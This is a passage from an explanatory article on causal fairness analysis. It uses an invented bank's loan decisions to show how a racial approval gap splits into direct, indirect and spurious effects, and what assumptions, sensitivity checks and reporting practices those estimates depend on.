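- IE(w→b | b) = E[Y(w, M(b)) | b] − E[Y(w) | b] = 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16
- SE(w→b) = E[Y(w) | b] − E[Y | w] = 0.58 − 0.61 = −0.03

The gap is then

E[Y | w] − E[Y | b] = DE(b→w | b) − IE(w→b | b) − SE(w→b) = 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.24.

The minus signs are needed because the indirect and spurious effects are measured in the opposite direction, from white to Black. Adding the three numbers instead would incorrectly give −14 points. This mistake is easy to make because papers use the same names for effects in different directions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines the indirect effect in the same direction as the direct effect, while *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it in the opposite direction.

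*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reverses the signs of the indirect and spurious effects before reporting them, so that all three numbers follow the same sign convention. This is the clearest practice, especially when the parts offset each other. In the paper's survey data on marijuana use and its data on diabetes, the minority group was younger. Because young people use more marijuana and have less diabetes, this age difference added 1.8 points to the gap in marijuana use and reduced the gap in diabetes by 5.2 points.

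Averaging over one group instead of everybody can also reveal a direct effect that the natural direct effect misses. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that favours men by 20 points among its younger applicants and women by 20 points among its older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the natural direct effect of sex is zero. But female applicants are more often young, so the direct effect averaged over them alone is between 3 and 4 points against women. Within each age group, the direct effect is the full 20 points. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore advise testing within groups defined by the confounders whenever the overall direct effect appears absent.

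### Formulas for discrete data

Nobody can observe what a Black applicant's income would have been had the applicant been white. But under the standard fairness model, with its assumptions about hidden common causes, Zhang and Bareinboim prove that these averages reduce to ordinary conditional probabilities. Let y stand for approval, m for a combination of mediator values, c for a combination of confounder values, and a for the group over which the analyst averages. Each sum runs over every m and c:

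DE(b→w | a) = Σ [P(y | w, m, c) − P(y | b, m, c)] × P(m | b, c) × P(c | a)

IE(b→w | a) = Σ P(y | b, m, c) × [P(m | w, c) − P(m | b, c)] × P(c | a)

SE(b→w) = Σ P(y | b, m, c) × P(m | b, c) × [P(c | w) − P(c | b)]

Swapping b and w throughout gives the effects in the other direction. Replacing P(c | a) with P(c), the distribution among all applicants, gives the natural direct and indirect effects. The summary table in Plečko and Bareinboim has the last bracket the other way round from the paper's definition, so the sign of a spurious effect copied from the table needs checking.

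Each formula changes one factor and holds the others fixed. The direct formula compares the two groups' approval rates among people with the same mediators and confounders, then averages the differences. The indirect formula keeps Black applicants' approval rate for each combination of mediators and changes how common each combination is. The spurious formula changes only the mix of confounders.

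The original loan example, without regions, has four combinations of postcode and income.

| Postcode and income | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Share of white applicants | Share of Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, high | 80% | 75% | 48% | 12% |
| Good, low | 50% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Adverse, high | 60% | 55% | 12% | 28% |
| Adverse, low | 30% | 25% | 8% | 42% |

The difference between the approval rates is 5 points in every row, so the direct effect is 5 points however the rows are weighted. Applying the Black approval rates to the white applicants' shares gives (0.75 × 0.48) + (0.45 × 0.32) + (0.55 × 0.12) + (0.25 × 0.08) = 0.59. Subtracting the actual Black approval rate of 0.43 gives an indirect effect of 16 points.

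If every relationship is linear, the sums simplify to products of regression coefficients. The direct effect is the coefficient of race in a regression of approval on everything else. The effect through income is the coefficient from race to income times the coefficient from income to approval, here 0.20 × 0.30. The direction also no longer matters, and Zhang and Bareinboim show that the three parts add up with plus signs.

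### Dividing the indirect effect among paths

The 16 indirect points combine the effect through income, which the bank may be able to justify, with the effect through postcode, which it may not. Path-specific effects separate the two. A path-specific effect is the change in the approval rate when race changes from b to w along a chosen set of paths and stays at b along all the others.

Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, give a recipe for calculating it. First write the Black approval rate as a sum over incomes i and postcodes p:

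Σ P(y | b, i, p) × P(i | b) × P(p | b) = 0.43

There is one factor for each variable that race affects. Then find the factors for the variables where a chosen path leaves race, and change b to w in those factors only. For the path race → postcode → approval, only the last factor changes:

Σ P(y | b, i, p) × P(i | b) × P(p | w) = 0.53

The effect through postcode is therefore 10 points. Changing only the middle factor gives 0.49, so the effect through income is 6 points. Changing only the first gives 0.48, so the direct effect is 5 points, as before. This method does not always work. If postcode also affected income, for example, the data would not be enough to isolate the effect along the path from race through postcode straight to approval. The next section covers this problem along with the assumptions.

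Zhang and colleagues counted an effect in the Adult data as discrimination only if it exceeded 5 points, a threshold they attribute to British legislation of 1975 on sex discrimination. The bank's direct effect is exactly 5 points, so it passes their test for direct discrimination, even though its officers take points away from every Black applicant for being Black. A threshold is useful for ignoring noise in an estimate, but a small average effect doesn't show that a decision-maker disregarded race.

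### Retraining without race

Now suppose the bank trains a model on the officers' decisions, with postcode and income as the only inputs. With enough data, a flexible model will predict the average approval rate for each combination of postcode and income, which depends on the share of applicants with that combination who are Black. For example, Black applicants make up 84% of those with an adverse postcode and a low income, so the prediction for that group is (0.84 × 0.25) + (0.16 × 0.30) = 0.258.

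| Postcode and income | Black share of these applicants | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse, high | 70% | 0.565 |
| Adverse, low | 84% | 0.258 |
| Good, high | 20% | 0.790 |
| Good, low | 36% | 0.482 |

Race is not an input, so its direct effect on the prediction is zero. The average prediction is still 62.2% for white applicants and 44.8% for Black applicants, a gap of 17.4 points. The gap would be 16 points if none of the officers' direct penalty remained, so about 1.4 points of the old direct discrimination now pass through postcode and income.

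Most of the increase passes through postcode, which predicts race better than income does. An adverse postcode now subtracts about 22.4 points instead of 20, while a high income adds about 30.8 instead of 30. The effect through postcode rises from 10 points to 11.2, and the effect through income from 6 to 6.2.

How much of the direct penalty remains depends on how well the inputs predict race. The average Black applicant shares a postcode type and income level with a group that is 63.8% Black, compared with 36.2% for the average white applicant. The difference is about 27.5 points, so about 27.5% of the 5-point penalty remains, or 1.4 points. If the bank added first names, schools and other clues until the inputs predicted race perfectly, all 5 points would remain, even though the direct effect would still be zero.

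The model also redistributes the penalty among applicants. White applicants with low incomes and adverse postcodes had a 30% chance of approval from the officers but get a score of 25.8% from the model, because most applicants in the data with similar incomes and postcodes are Black. Black applicants with high incomes and good postcodes go from 75% to 79%. An auditor can tell that 1.4 of the 17.4 indirect points began as a direct penalty only by comparing the breakdown of the predictions with that of the officers' decisions.

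Leaving race out narrowed the gap in this case because the direct effect hurt Black applicants. If the officers had instead given Black applicants 5 extra points, the original gap would have been 11 points, and retraining without race would have widened it to 14.6.

Mahajan reports a real case in which removing race from a model's inputs made matters worse, but the evidence is hard to accept. The model predicted law students' grades from race, sex, college grades and test results. Mahajan found that changing a Black student's race would alter the predicted grade by only 0.001 if the model used race, and would raise it by 0.50 if the model didn't. But she also found a racial gap of 0.978 in the predictions of the model that used race, and her graph had no confounders. In such a graph, the average effect of changing race equals the gap, so it can't be close to zero here.

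These figures describe scores, and the breakdown can change when the bank applies a cutoff to the scores. If it approves everyone with a score above 0.5, it accepts all the high-income applicants and nobody else. The gap in approvals is then 20 points, all of it through income. If the cutoff is 0.6, the bank approves only people with both a high income and a good postcode. They make up 48% of white applicants and 12% of Black applicants, so the gap rises to 36 points.

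### Why the parts have no unique size

In the original example, the race penalty was the same for all Black applicants. Suppose instead that the officers take 10 points from Black applicants with low incomes and nothing from those with high incomes. The approval rate is still 64% for White applicants but is now 42% for Black applicants, so the gap is 22 points.

The direct effect now depends on whose incomes the analyst uses. Among Black applicants, 60% have low incomes, so the penalty averages 0.60 × 10 = 6 points across the group. If they had white applicants' incomes, only 40% would face the penalty, and it would average 4 points. The effect of race therefore depends on income, which statisticians call an interaction.

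| Order of the changes | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Black applicants as white, then change their incomes and postcodes | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Change their incomes and postcodes, then treat them as white | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 17 | 22 |

Both orders account for the whole gap. But adding the natural direct effect (6) to the natural indirect effect (18), both calculated from b to w, gives 24, which is 2 points too many. Raising incomes to the white level would move a fifth of the Black applicants out of the low-income group, where the 10-point penalty applies. Either raising incomes or ending the penalty would gain them the same 2 points, so the sum counts those points twice. Reversing the direction of the indirect effect, as in the formula for the gap, avoids the double counting.

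A two-point interaction may not matter much, but interactions can be far larger. In an abstract simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, changing the protected attribute along the direct path alone lowered the probability of the outcome by about 81 points, and changing it only along the path through the mediator lowered it by about 80. Changing both at once made almost no difference. The gap between the groups was under 1 point, so an auditor who looked only at that gap would have missed both effects.

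The ambiguity is easy to overlook in a verbal definition. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) describes the direct effect as the disparity that would remain if students with and without the diagnosis had identical backgrounds and engagement with school. If the diagnosis interacts with background or engagement, the size of that disparity depends on which background and engagement all the students are assumed to have.

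Each figure in the loan example corresponds to a different repair. The gap falls by 6 points, to 16, if the officers stop penalising low-income Black applicants, and by 4 points, to 18, if they start penalising low-income white applicants in the same way. The 6-point figure is the right measure of how much the officers' conduct harmed Black applicants, because it is the average loss to the actual applicants at their actual incomes.

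Zhang and Bareinboim use their formula to predict the results of repairs in this way. They simulate a gap of 35.2 points and find that removing the spurious part would leave 12.1, removing the direct part 27.7, and removing the indirect part 30.6. These results imply that 23.1 points are spurious and 4.6 indirect, although the paper swaps those two figures when it adds up the parts. Subtracting a part gives the right prediction only if the repair matches the reference group used in the calculation. For example, subtracting 4 would be wrong for a bank that planned to drop the penalty.

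Plečko and Bareinboim prefer not to choose an order, and average the two. Their symmetric effects are:

- Direct: ½ × [DE(b→w | a) − DE(w→b | a)]
- Indirect: ½ × [IE(b→w | a) − IE(w→b | a)]

In the example, DE(b→w) is 6 and DE(w→b) is −4, so the symmetric direct effect is 5. Mahajan uses the same averages. They treat the two groups alike and add up with plus signs, so they are convenient for a summary. But no actual repair would change the gap by 5 points. It seems better to report the two figures as well as the symmetric effect, particularly if their sizes are far apart.

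Shingaki and Kuroki (2024), in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, avoid minus signs differently, by measuring the direct effect with the mediators already at the other group's values. Their figures here would be 4 and 18. The sum looks neater, but these are just the figures in the second row of the table, and a reader who saw only the total might not realise that there was a choice.

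The symmetric averages remove the dependence on the order in which race and the mediators change, but the analyst must still choose which group's distribution of confounders to average over. If the strict branches in the example with regions and the flat 5-point penalty deduct 10 points from white applicants and 20 from Black applicants, the gap becomes 30 points. Averaged over the Black applicants, who mostly live in the strict region, the direct effect is 11 points, the indirect effect 16 and the spurious effect 3. Averaged over the white applicants, the figures are 8, 16 and 6. The symmetric direct effect is still 11 in the first case and 8 in the second, because the symmetric average doesn't change which group's distribution of regions is used.

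Dividing the indirect effect among mediators raises the same problem. With the 0.6 cutoff, an applicant needs both a high income and a good postcode. If postcodes change first, they account for 20 of the 36 points and income for 16. If incomes change first, postcodes account for 30 and income for 6. A bank that wanted to defend its use of income and play down its use of postcode could choose the first order without making an arithmetic error.

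Shingaki and Kuroki also define ratio versions of the effects, which multiply instead of adding. The direct effect can be ambiguous as a ratio even when it is not ambiguous as a difference. In the original loan example, white applicants are 1.49 times as likely as Black applicants to get a loan. The direct ratio is 0.64/0.59, or 1.08, with white applicants' incomes and postcodes, and 0.48/0.43, or 1.12, with Black applicants'. The direct difference is exactly 5 points with either group's incomes and postcodes.

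Percentages of the gap are easy to interpret when all the parts have the same sign, as in the example here, where five points out of 21 is 24%. But if a positive part offsets a negative one, one share can exceed 100% while another falls below zero. Shingaki and Kuroki propose proportion measures partly because most existing measures of discrimination do not stay between zero and one.

### Estimators and software

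With two mediators, an analyst can count the applicants in each of the four combinations. Ten features with four categories each make more than a million combinations, most of them empty even in a large bank's records. The analyst then has to estimate the probabilities with models.

The analyst can predict approval from race and the other features, then average the predictions as in the formulas above, or can reweight the applicants instead. To estimate what would happen if the officers treated Black applicants as white, the analyst gives each white applicant a weight equal to the ratio of Black to white applicants with the same features. In the loan example, a white applicant with a low income and an adverse postcode counts 5.25 times (0.84/0.16), and one with a high income and a good postcode counts 0.25 times (0.20/0.80). The weighted white approval rate is 48%, the correct value. But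 out of 1,000 white applicants, the 80 with low incomes and adverse postcodes carry 42% of the weight, so a few unusual decisions among them could noticeably change the result.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. For E[Y(w)], one model gives μ(w, C), the predicted approval rate of white applicants with confounders C. A second gives p(w | C), the probability that someone with those confounders is white. The estimate is the average over all applicants of

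μ(w, C) + 1(A = w) × [Y − μ(w, C)] / p(w | C),

where 1(A = w) is one for white applicants and zero for everyone else. The second term is a correction based on the first model's errors. If the approval model is right, the errors cancel out on average and the correction disappears. If the approval model is wrong but the race model is right, the correction removes the bias. The analyst therefore needs only one of the two models to be right.

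Plečko and Bareinboim first describe an estimator of E[Y(w, M(b))] that uses three models and still works if one of them is wrong. It requires the probability of every combination of mediators, which is hard to estimate when there are many mediators. Their software uses a later version, by Helmut Farbmacher and co-authors, which instead predicts race from the mediators and confounders. This version also uses cross-fitting, which splits the records into several parts and makes the predictions for each part with models trained on the others. The analyst can then use flexible machine-learning models without testing them on the records they were trained on. Neither version protects against a wrong graph, so if income is really a confounder, a doubly robust estimate of its effect as a mediator will be wrong even though it is precise.

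The software is an R package called faircause. Its main function, fairness_cookbook, takes the dataset, the column names for the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome, and the two groups to compare. Analysts don't have to explain why they list a column as a mediator. *Outcome Control*, an online worked example about who gets cancer surgery, runs the whole analysis with one call. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend a 95% confidence interval for each part, calculated by the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the records.

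Mahajan's CausalFairnessInAction is a Python package that calculates the symmetric effects, although her paper listed the code as forthcoming. Estimating the probabilities directly takes about two seconds for 50,000 records, and approximating them with bell-shaped distributions takes half a second or less. FairMind, the program that Berarducci and colleagues used on the Adult data, applies the discrete formulas and has a language model write a report on the results. It has a public web page, and its code is published.

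These programs do not all calculate the same quantities. FairMind averages over all applicants, changes race before the mediators, and defines the spurious effect as the gap minus the total effect. Mahajan's package averages over one group and over both orders of changing race and the mediators. Two analysts with the same data and graph could therefore report different direct effects even if neither made an error, so a published figure should come with the direction of the change, the reference group and the order.

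## Checking the assumptions behind the numbers

The formulas for splitting a gap produce numbers even when the graph is wrong. The numbers equal the true effects only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. Most of these concern variables or people missing from the data. The invented bank's true split is known, so it can be used to show how much each failed assumption changes the result. Of the 21-point gap, 5 points are a direct penalty for being Black, 6 pass through income and 10 pass through postcode. The table gives the direct effect an analyst would calculate if the assumptions failed one at a time.

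| What goes wrong | Estimated direct effect (true penalty: 5 points) | Can the bank's data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income is missing from the database | 11 | No |
| One income record in five is wrong | 8.9 | Only by checking a sample of records |
| One race record in ten is wrong | 3.4 | Only by asking applicants again |
| Region affects who applies and how strict the branch is, but is missing | 8 | No |
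| Family wealth affects income and approval, but is missing | 2.5 | No |
| The penalty passes through the officers' own ratings | 0 | No |

### What the database leaves out

Suppose applicants bring paper payslips and nobody enters the figures into the database. The officers still respond to income, but the analyst can only compare applicants with the same type of postcode. In good postcodes, officers approve 68% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants, and in adverse ones 48% and 37%. The gap is 11 points in both, of which 5 come from the penalty and 6 pass through income.

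The direct effect of 11 points is correct for a graph without income, but it should not be read as the officers' response to race. To avoid this mistake, the analyst can list everything the officers saw when they decided and compare the list with the dataset's columns. Hiring data often do badly on this check, because a manager reads a whole CV and the database may keep only the degree and years of experience.

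Omitting a common cause of race and approval from the data also inflates the estimated direct effect. In the version of the example with regions, 3 points of the 24-point gap are spurious. Without a column for region, the analyst finds an 8-point difference between Black and white applicants with the same income and postcode, and reports all of it as direct.

If the missing variable is a common cause of race and a mediator, the estimate of the direct effect is still correct, but the rest of the split is wrong. White applicants are 20 points more likely to have a high income. Suppose 5 of those points come from where the applicants' families lived, not from an effect of race. Comparing applicants with equal incomes blocks this path, so the estimated direct effect is still 5 points. But 1.5 of the 6 points attributed to income are spurious.

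A missing common cause of a mediator and the outcome is harder to spot, because it need not be related to race. Suppose half of each group comes from wealthy families. Family wealth makes a high income 40 points more likely, and it raises the chance of approval by 30 points because the officers expect parents to help with repayments. Then 75% of high-income Black applicants come from wealthy families, against 67% of high-income white applicants, because fewer Black applicants reach a high income without family wealth. Among low-income applicants, the figures are 33% and 25%. So at either income level, Black applicants have an unrecorded advantage of about 2.5 points in approval, which hides half of the penalty and raises the estimated effect through income from 6 points to 8.5.

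Randomising the protected attribute does not solve the problem Kruskal raised about Berkeley. When researchers assign names to CVs at random, the name shares no causes with any other variable. But if they then try to separate the effect that passes through the reader's impression of competence, an unrecorded cause of both the impression and the decision can still distort the result.

Adjusting for more columns can hide direct discrimination. Suppose the officers also rate each applicant's reliability, and penalize Black applicants only through this rating. Black applicants are 25 percentage points more likely to get a low rating than white applicants with the same income and postcode, and a low rating takes off 20 points, so the average penalty is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. An analyst who lists the rating as a mediator will find no direct effect. If someone then labels the rating a justified feature,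 the results will show no discrimination. Interview scores and performance reviews carry the same risk in hiring and promotion.

The analyst cannot tell from the data whether the low ratings were deserved, but can find out who produced each column. If the people suspected of discriminating produced a column, the analyst can run the analysis with and without it. Here the two estimates of the officers' penalty are 0 and 5 points. If the ratings partly reflected real differences between applicants, the penalty would be between the two.

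### Errors, empty cells and selection

Errors in a mediator have part of the effect of leaving it out. Suppose the database has the wrong income category for a random 20% of applicants. Among applicants recorded as having high incomes, 86% of white applicants but only 73% of Black applicants actually have them, because a "high" record is more likely to be a mistake in a group where high incomes are rarer. The gap is also 13 points among those recorded as having low incomes. Comparing people with the same recorded income therefore removes only part of the real income difference, and the rest adds 3.9 points to the estimated direct effect. With errors in 10% of records, the estimate would be 7.2 points. If the income column were pure noise, it would be 11 points, the same as leaving income out.

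Errors in recorded race usually do the opposite and make the direct effect look smaller. If a random 10% of each group is recorded as the other group, the measured gap shrinks from 21 points to 16.8 and the estimated direct effect from 5 to about 3.4. The bias is likely to be harder to predict when race is inferred from names and addresses, because the errors will be related to postcode.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) presents a way to test how much such errors could matter. The user adds the suspected error to a causal graph and sets a limit on it, such as the largest share of labels that could be wrong. An optimisation program then finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure within that limit. On the COMPAS data, its ranges matched those other researchers had derived algebraically. However, the measures compare rates between groups rather than estimating direct and indirect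 effects. An R package described in R-universe's *Sensitivity Analyses for Unmeasured Confounding and Other Biases* handles confounding, measurement error and selection bias, separately or together.

Overlap is the one assumption that an analyst can largely check in the data. It requires members of both groups at every combination of mediators and confounders that the formulas compare. If 80 of a bank's 1,000 white applicants have a low income and an adverse postcode, adding five more yes-or-no features would divide those 80 among 32 combinations, an average of 2.5 each, and some combinations would have no white applicants. Estimates for those combinations would come entirely from the statistical model's extrapolation. The analyst can restrict the comparison to combinations that contain both groups, but should then report what share of applicants this excludes.

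Merging categories improves overlap but makes measurement less accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite sparse data as another reason for their two-category version of the Adult dataset, but such coarse categories distort the direct effect much as errors in the records do.

Finally, the analysis assumes that a person's inclusion in the data did not depend on anything affected by both race and another cause of the decision. If branch staff discourage Black customers from applying unless their finances are excellent, the Black applicants in the file will be stronger than the white ones in ways the file may not record, and the analysis will underestimate the direct penalty. The discouraged customers left no record, so only an outside source, such as a survey of people who considered borrowing, can show that they are missing.

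### When a correct graph is not enough

Some effects cannot be calculated even when the graph is right, every variable is in the file and the number of applicants is unlimited. Suppose residents of good postcodes live nearer to well-paid jobs, so that 60% of them have high incomes, against 30% in adverse postcodes. Race affects income only in this way. The bank approves applicants who have both a high income and a good postcode, and nobody else. The graph has four variables, and race reaches approval by two paths:

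- race → postcode → approval
- race → postcode → income → approval

As before, 80% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have good postcodes. The approval rates are therefore 48% and 18%.

The bank's lawyers might accept the path through income and ask how large the effect is along the other path. To calculate it, we have to imagine Black applicants whose loan forms show the postcode they would have had if white, but whose income comes from their real postcode. The approval rate in this imagined case depends on how many applicants have a good postcode and would also have had one if white. The data show that 30% have good postcodes and that 80% would have had them if white, but not how many people are in both groups. If all of the 30% are in both, the approval rate is 33%. If only 10% of applicants are in both, which is the smallest share possible, it is 27%. The effect along the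 path that avoids income is therefore between 9 and 15 points, and more data will not narrow the range.

Postcode is called a recanting witness here because it has to take one value for one path and a different value for the other. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that the effect along a chosen set of paths cannot be computed if one of those paths goes through some variable W and another path from W to the outcome lies outside the set. The effect can be computed in every other case, provided there are no hidden common causes. The single arrow from race to approval never has this problem, because there is no variable between the two. The indirect effect as a whole does not have it either, since every path through a mediator then belongs to the chosen set.

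For the difficult cases, Zhang and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds, and their program returns "unknown" if the threshold for discrimination lies between them. The bounds are valid but loose. In the postcode example they run from −18 to 21 points, because the formula does not use the fact that 80% of the applicants would have had good postcodes if white. No difficult cases arose in their graphs of the Adult and Dutch census data.

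Natural direct and indirect effects rest on a related condition, the cross-world assumption. Y(w, M(b)) is the decision an applicant would get if they were white but had the income they would have if Black, and no experiment can produce that combination. To estimate its average, we must assume that among people with the same confounders, the income someone would have if Black is independent of the decision they would get if white with any given income. Unrecorded family wealth violates this assumption. So does a common cause of the mediator and the outcome that is affected by race, even if it is recorded. Schooling is an example if it affects both income and approval. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* describes such variables as almost always present in research on health inequalities, because social and economic circumstances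 affect almost all aspects of life.

One solution is to treat schooling and income as a single block of mediators, as the standard fairness model does, and give up on separating them. Another is to calculate interventional effects, which Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and James Robins introduced in 2014. Instead of giving each applicant the income that they personally would have had, the analyst gives each one an income drawn at random from those of the other group. Let L stand for the recorded common cause that race affects, such as schooling. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* sets out the formula, which in the loan notation is

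E[Y(w, M̃(b))] = Σ P(y | w, l, m, c) × P(l | w, c) × P(m | b, c) × P(c).

M̃(b) is the random draw, and the sum runs over every l, m and c. No applicant has to be in two situations at once, so the cross-world assumption is no longer necessary, and L may depend on race. Course notes from the University of Washington list the other conditions, which still apply and rule out any unrecorded common cause of race and the mediator, race and the outcome, or the mediator and the outcome. An analyst who switches to interventional effects to avoid the problem of family wealth will get the same wrong answer of 2.5 points.

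Interventional effects also may not add up to the real gap. In the postcode example, 39% of Black applicants and 54% of white applicants have high incomes. If the analyst shuffles incomes at random within each group, the Black approval rate falls from 18% to 0.30 × 0.39 = 11.7%, because a good postcode no longer goes together with a high income. Drawing Black applicants' postcodes from those of white applicants raises the rate by 19.5 points, and drawing their incomes the same way adds another 12. The total is 31.5 points, but the real gap is 30.

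### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Analysts cannot rule out a hidden common cause from the data alone, so they calculate how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden cause of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger causes until the effect disappears. Someone who knows the field then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible.

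The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduces this to one number. An abstract by VanderWeele defines it as the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result completely. For a ratio of two rates, RR,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If RR is below one, the analyst uses 1/RR instead.

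In the loan example, the direct effect as a ratio is 0.48/0.43, or 1.12, which gives an E-value of about 1.48. Among applicants with the same income and postcode, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both race and approval by a ratio of about 1.48 each to account for the whole direct effect. If its association with one were weaker, its association with the other would have to be stronger.

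Compare this with income, a variable in the file. High incomes are 1.5 times as common among the white applicants, and a high income multiplies the chance of approval by at least 1.6. A hidden factor as strong as income could therefore explain away the officers' penalty, and the bank's lawyers could fairly argue this. Some results are much more robust. CRAN's *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions* includes a study in which infants fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection. The E-value is 7.3 for that estimate and 3.0 for the low end of the confidence interval, where the ratio is 1.8. Software such as sctrial reports both E-values, and the second is more cautious to quote.

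The E-value depends on which outcome we compare. In the loan example, it is 1.42 if we compare refusals instead of approvals, although the officers' conduct is the same. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* shows that the bounds behind the E-value are not always the tightest possible, so explaining a result away may sometimes take a stronger factor than the E-value suggests. A small E-value also does not show that a factor strong enough to explain the result away exists.

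The standard E-value concerns hidden factors that create a false effect, but in the family wealth example the hidden factor concealed a real one. CRAN's examples include a version for this case, which gives the strength a hidden factor would need to move an estimate to any chosen value. Moving a ratio of 2.5 to 1.5 takes a factor of strength 2.72. An auditor who finds no direct effect at the bank could calculate how strong a factor would have to be to hide a true ratio of 1.12. The answer is again 1.48, so a finding of no discrimination can be just as fragile as a finding of discrimination.

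In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) calculate separate bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The user sets a number Γ, which limits how much the hidden factor's distribution within a group may differ from what it would be if group membership had been assigned from outside. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2 and the groups are of equal size, any value of the hidden factor may be up to a third more or less common in a group than it would be under outside assignment.

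In simulations where the true effect was known, the bounds contained it as long as Γ was large enough. For a prediction model trained without any fairness constraint, the bounds were 0.06 to 0.14 for the direct effect and −0.25 to −0.14 for the indirect effect. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates, but the true effects in those data are unknown, so the results can't show whether the bounds are correct. In practice, analysts have to choose Γ using knowledge of what the data leave out. The method covers hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with the outcome, a mediator or a recorded confounder, but not hidden causes shared by a mediator and the outcome, such as family wealth.

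Hidden causes can also link two features to each other. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, using data on US law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades from college grades and an admission test without any influence of race. They estimated how race affects college grades, and how race and college grades together affect the test result, then used only the unexplained part of each as input. If a hidden factor affects both college grades and the test, those estimates are wrong and traces of race remain in the inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues assumed different correlations between the two unexplained parts, calculated how each student's record would differ under each assumption if the student's race were different, and measured the average squared change in the prediction.

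The measured unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, then faster after that. The researchers suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial jump and numerical problems caused the rise at the end, so only the middle of the curve is informative. A second study found a similar pattern when it used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

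In both studies, the predictor scored as less unfair than ordinary models, whether or not those models used race as an input, even with strong hidden confounding. But the scores are hard to compare because they measure different things. The predictor's score is how much its own predictions change when race changes, while the ordinary models' score is how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's. That distance can be large for reasons that have little to do with race. The tests also covered only the total effect of race, although an appendix sketches an extension of the method to particular paths.

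### Ranges and rival graphs

Partial identification replaces a single estimate with a range of values that fit both the data and the graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* begins with the graphs the FCI algorithm allows and discards those that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it generates thousands of possible models of the hidden causes, guided by the data, and calculates the effect in each. This is feasible because a limited number of hidden types can represent any hidden cause of discrete variables. For four linked yes-or-no variables, 17 types (2⁴ + 1) are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the range covering 95% of the results contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

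The paper then examines COMPAS risk scores, counting a score above 5 as high. Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The paper puts the spurious effect of race between 23.5 and 27.7 points and the direct and indirect effects at exactly zero. But the final graph had no path of arrows from race to the score, so those zeros were assumptions. With both effects fixed at zero, the spurious effect must equal the whole gap, and its range reflects only the noise in estimating that gap.

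The estimates for sex are too imprecise to show whether the indirect and spurious effects are positive or negative. The gap between men and women was 6.3 points, but the indirect effect could be anywhere from −2.0 to 16.6 points and the spurious effect from −12.8 to 15.2. The results for age are inconsistent. The paper reports that being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score, based on a range from −23.5 to 0.1 points. But its estimate of the same direct effect averaged over all defendants ranges from −0.4 to 9.8 points, which is mostly in the opposite direction.

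A 95% range of this kind is also narrower than the worst-case range. When two models of the hidden causes fit the data equally well, the 95% range depends on how often the program tries each one, and more data will not correct that. The paper suggests using the lowest and highest results instead to approximate the worst case.

If several graphs are plausible, the same method pools their results with equal weight, although the COMPAS analysis used only one graph for each attribute. Pooling is risky because if one graph implies a direct effect of zero and another implies 16 points, their average of 8 is wrong under both. It is better to report each graph's results separately and name the arrow responsible for the difference. For the Adult data, this would mean reporting direct effects from −0.005 to 0.165 and stating that the answer depends mostly on the role of marriage.

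### Reporting the split

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a direct effect of sex of 0.204, with an interval from 0.189 to 0.221. The lower bound stayed at or above 0.172 at every strength of hidden confounding tested. Reporting the interval and this check is much more useful than reporting the estimate alone. To judge the result, readers also need to know what the strongest confounding tested would mean in practice, for example whether it is stronger or weaker than the influence of education.

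A defensible report starts with the graph and justifies each missing arrow that matters to the result. It lists what the decision-makers saw that the data do not contain, and identifies who produced any ratings or scores among the mediators. It gives the estimates with their confidence intervals, the reference group and the order of the changes. It also includes the number of applicants who had no counterpart in the other group. Finally, it shows how the split changes under rival graphs or without the disputed mediators, and how a hidden cause as strong as the strongest recorded one would affect it.

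For the invented bank, the main finding might read: "If officers had treated Black applicants as white, with their incomes and postcodes unchanged, the applicants' approval rate would have been 5 points higher. An unrecorded factor could account for this difference if it were as strongly related to race and approval as income is. We compared the database with 200 paper files and found no such factor." The last sentence would probably persuade a sceptical reader more than any of the formulas would, and the bank can only write it if someone has read the files.

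## Applying the method to lending

The best American lending data is on mortgages, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most lenders to report every application, with the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. Since 2018, all but the smallest lenders have also had to report the credit score, the debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income), the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and any recommendation from automated underwriting software. The public data omits credit scores, so researchers without access to the confidential version have to estimate them or do without.

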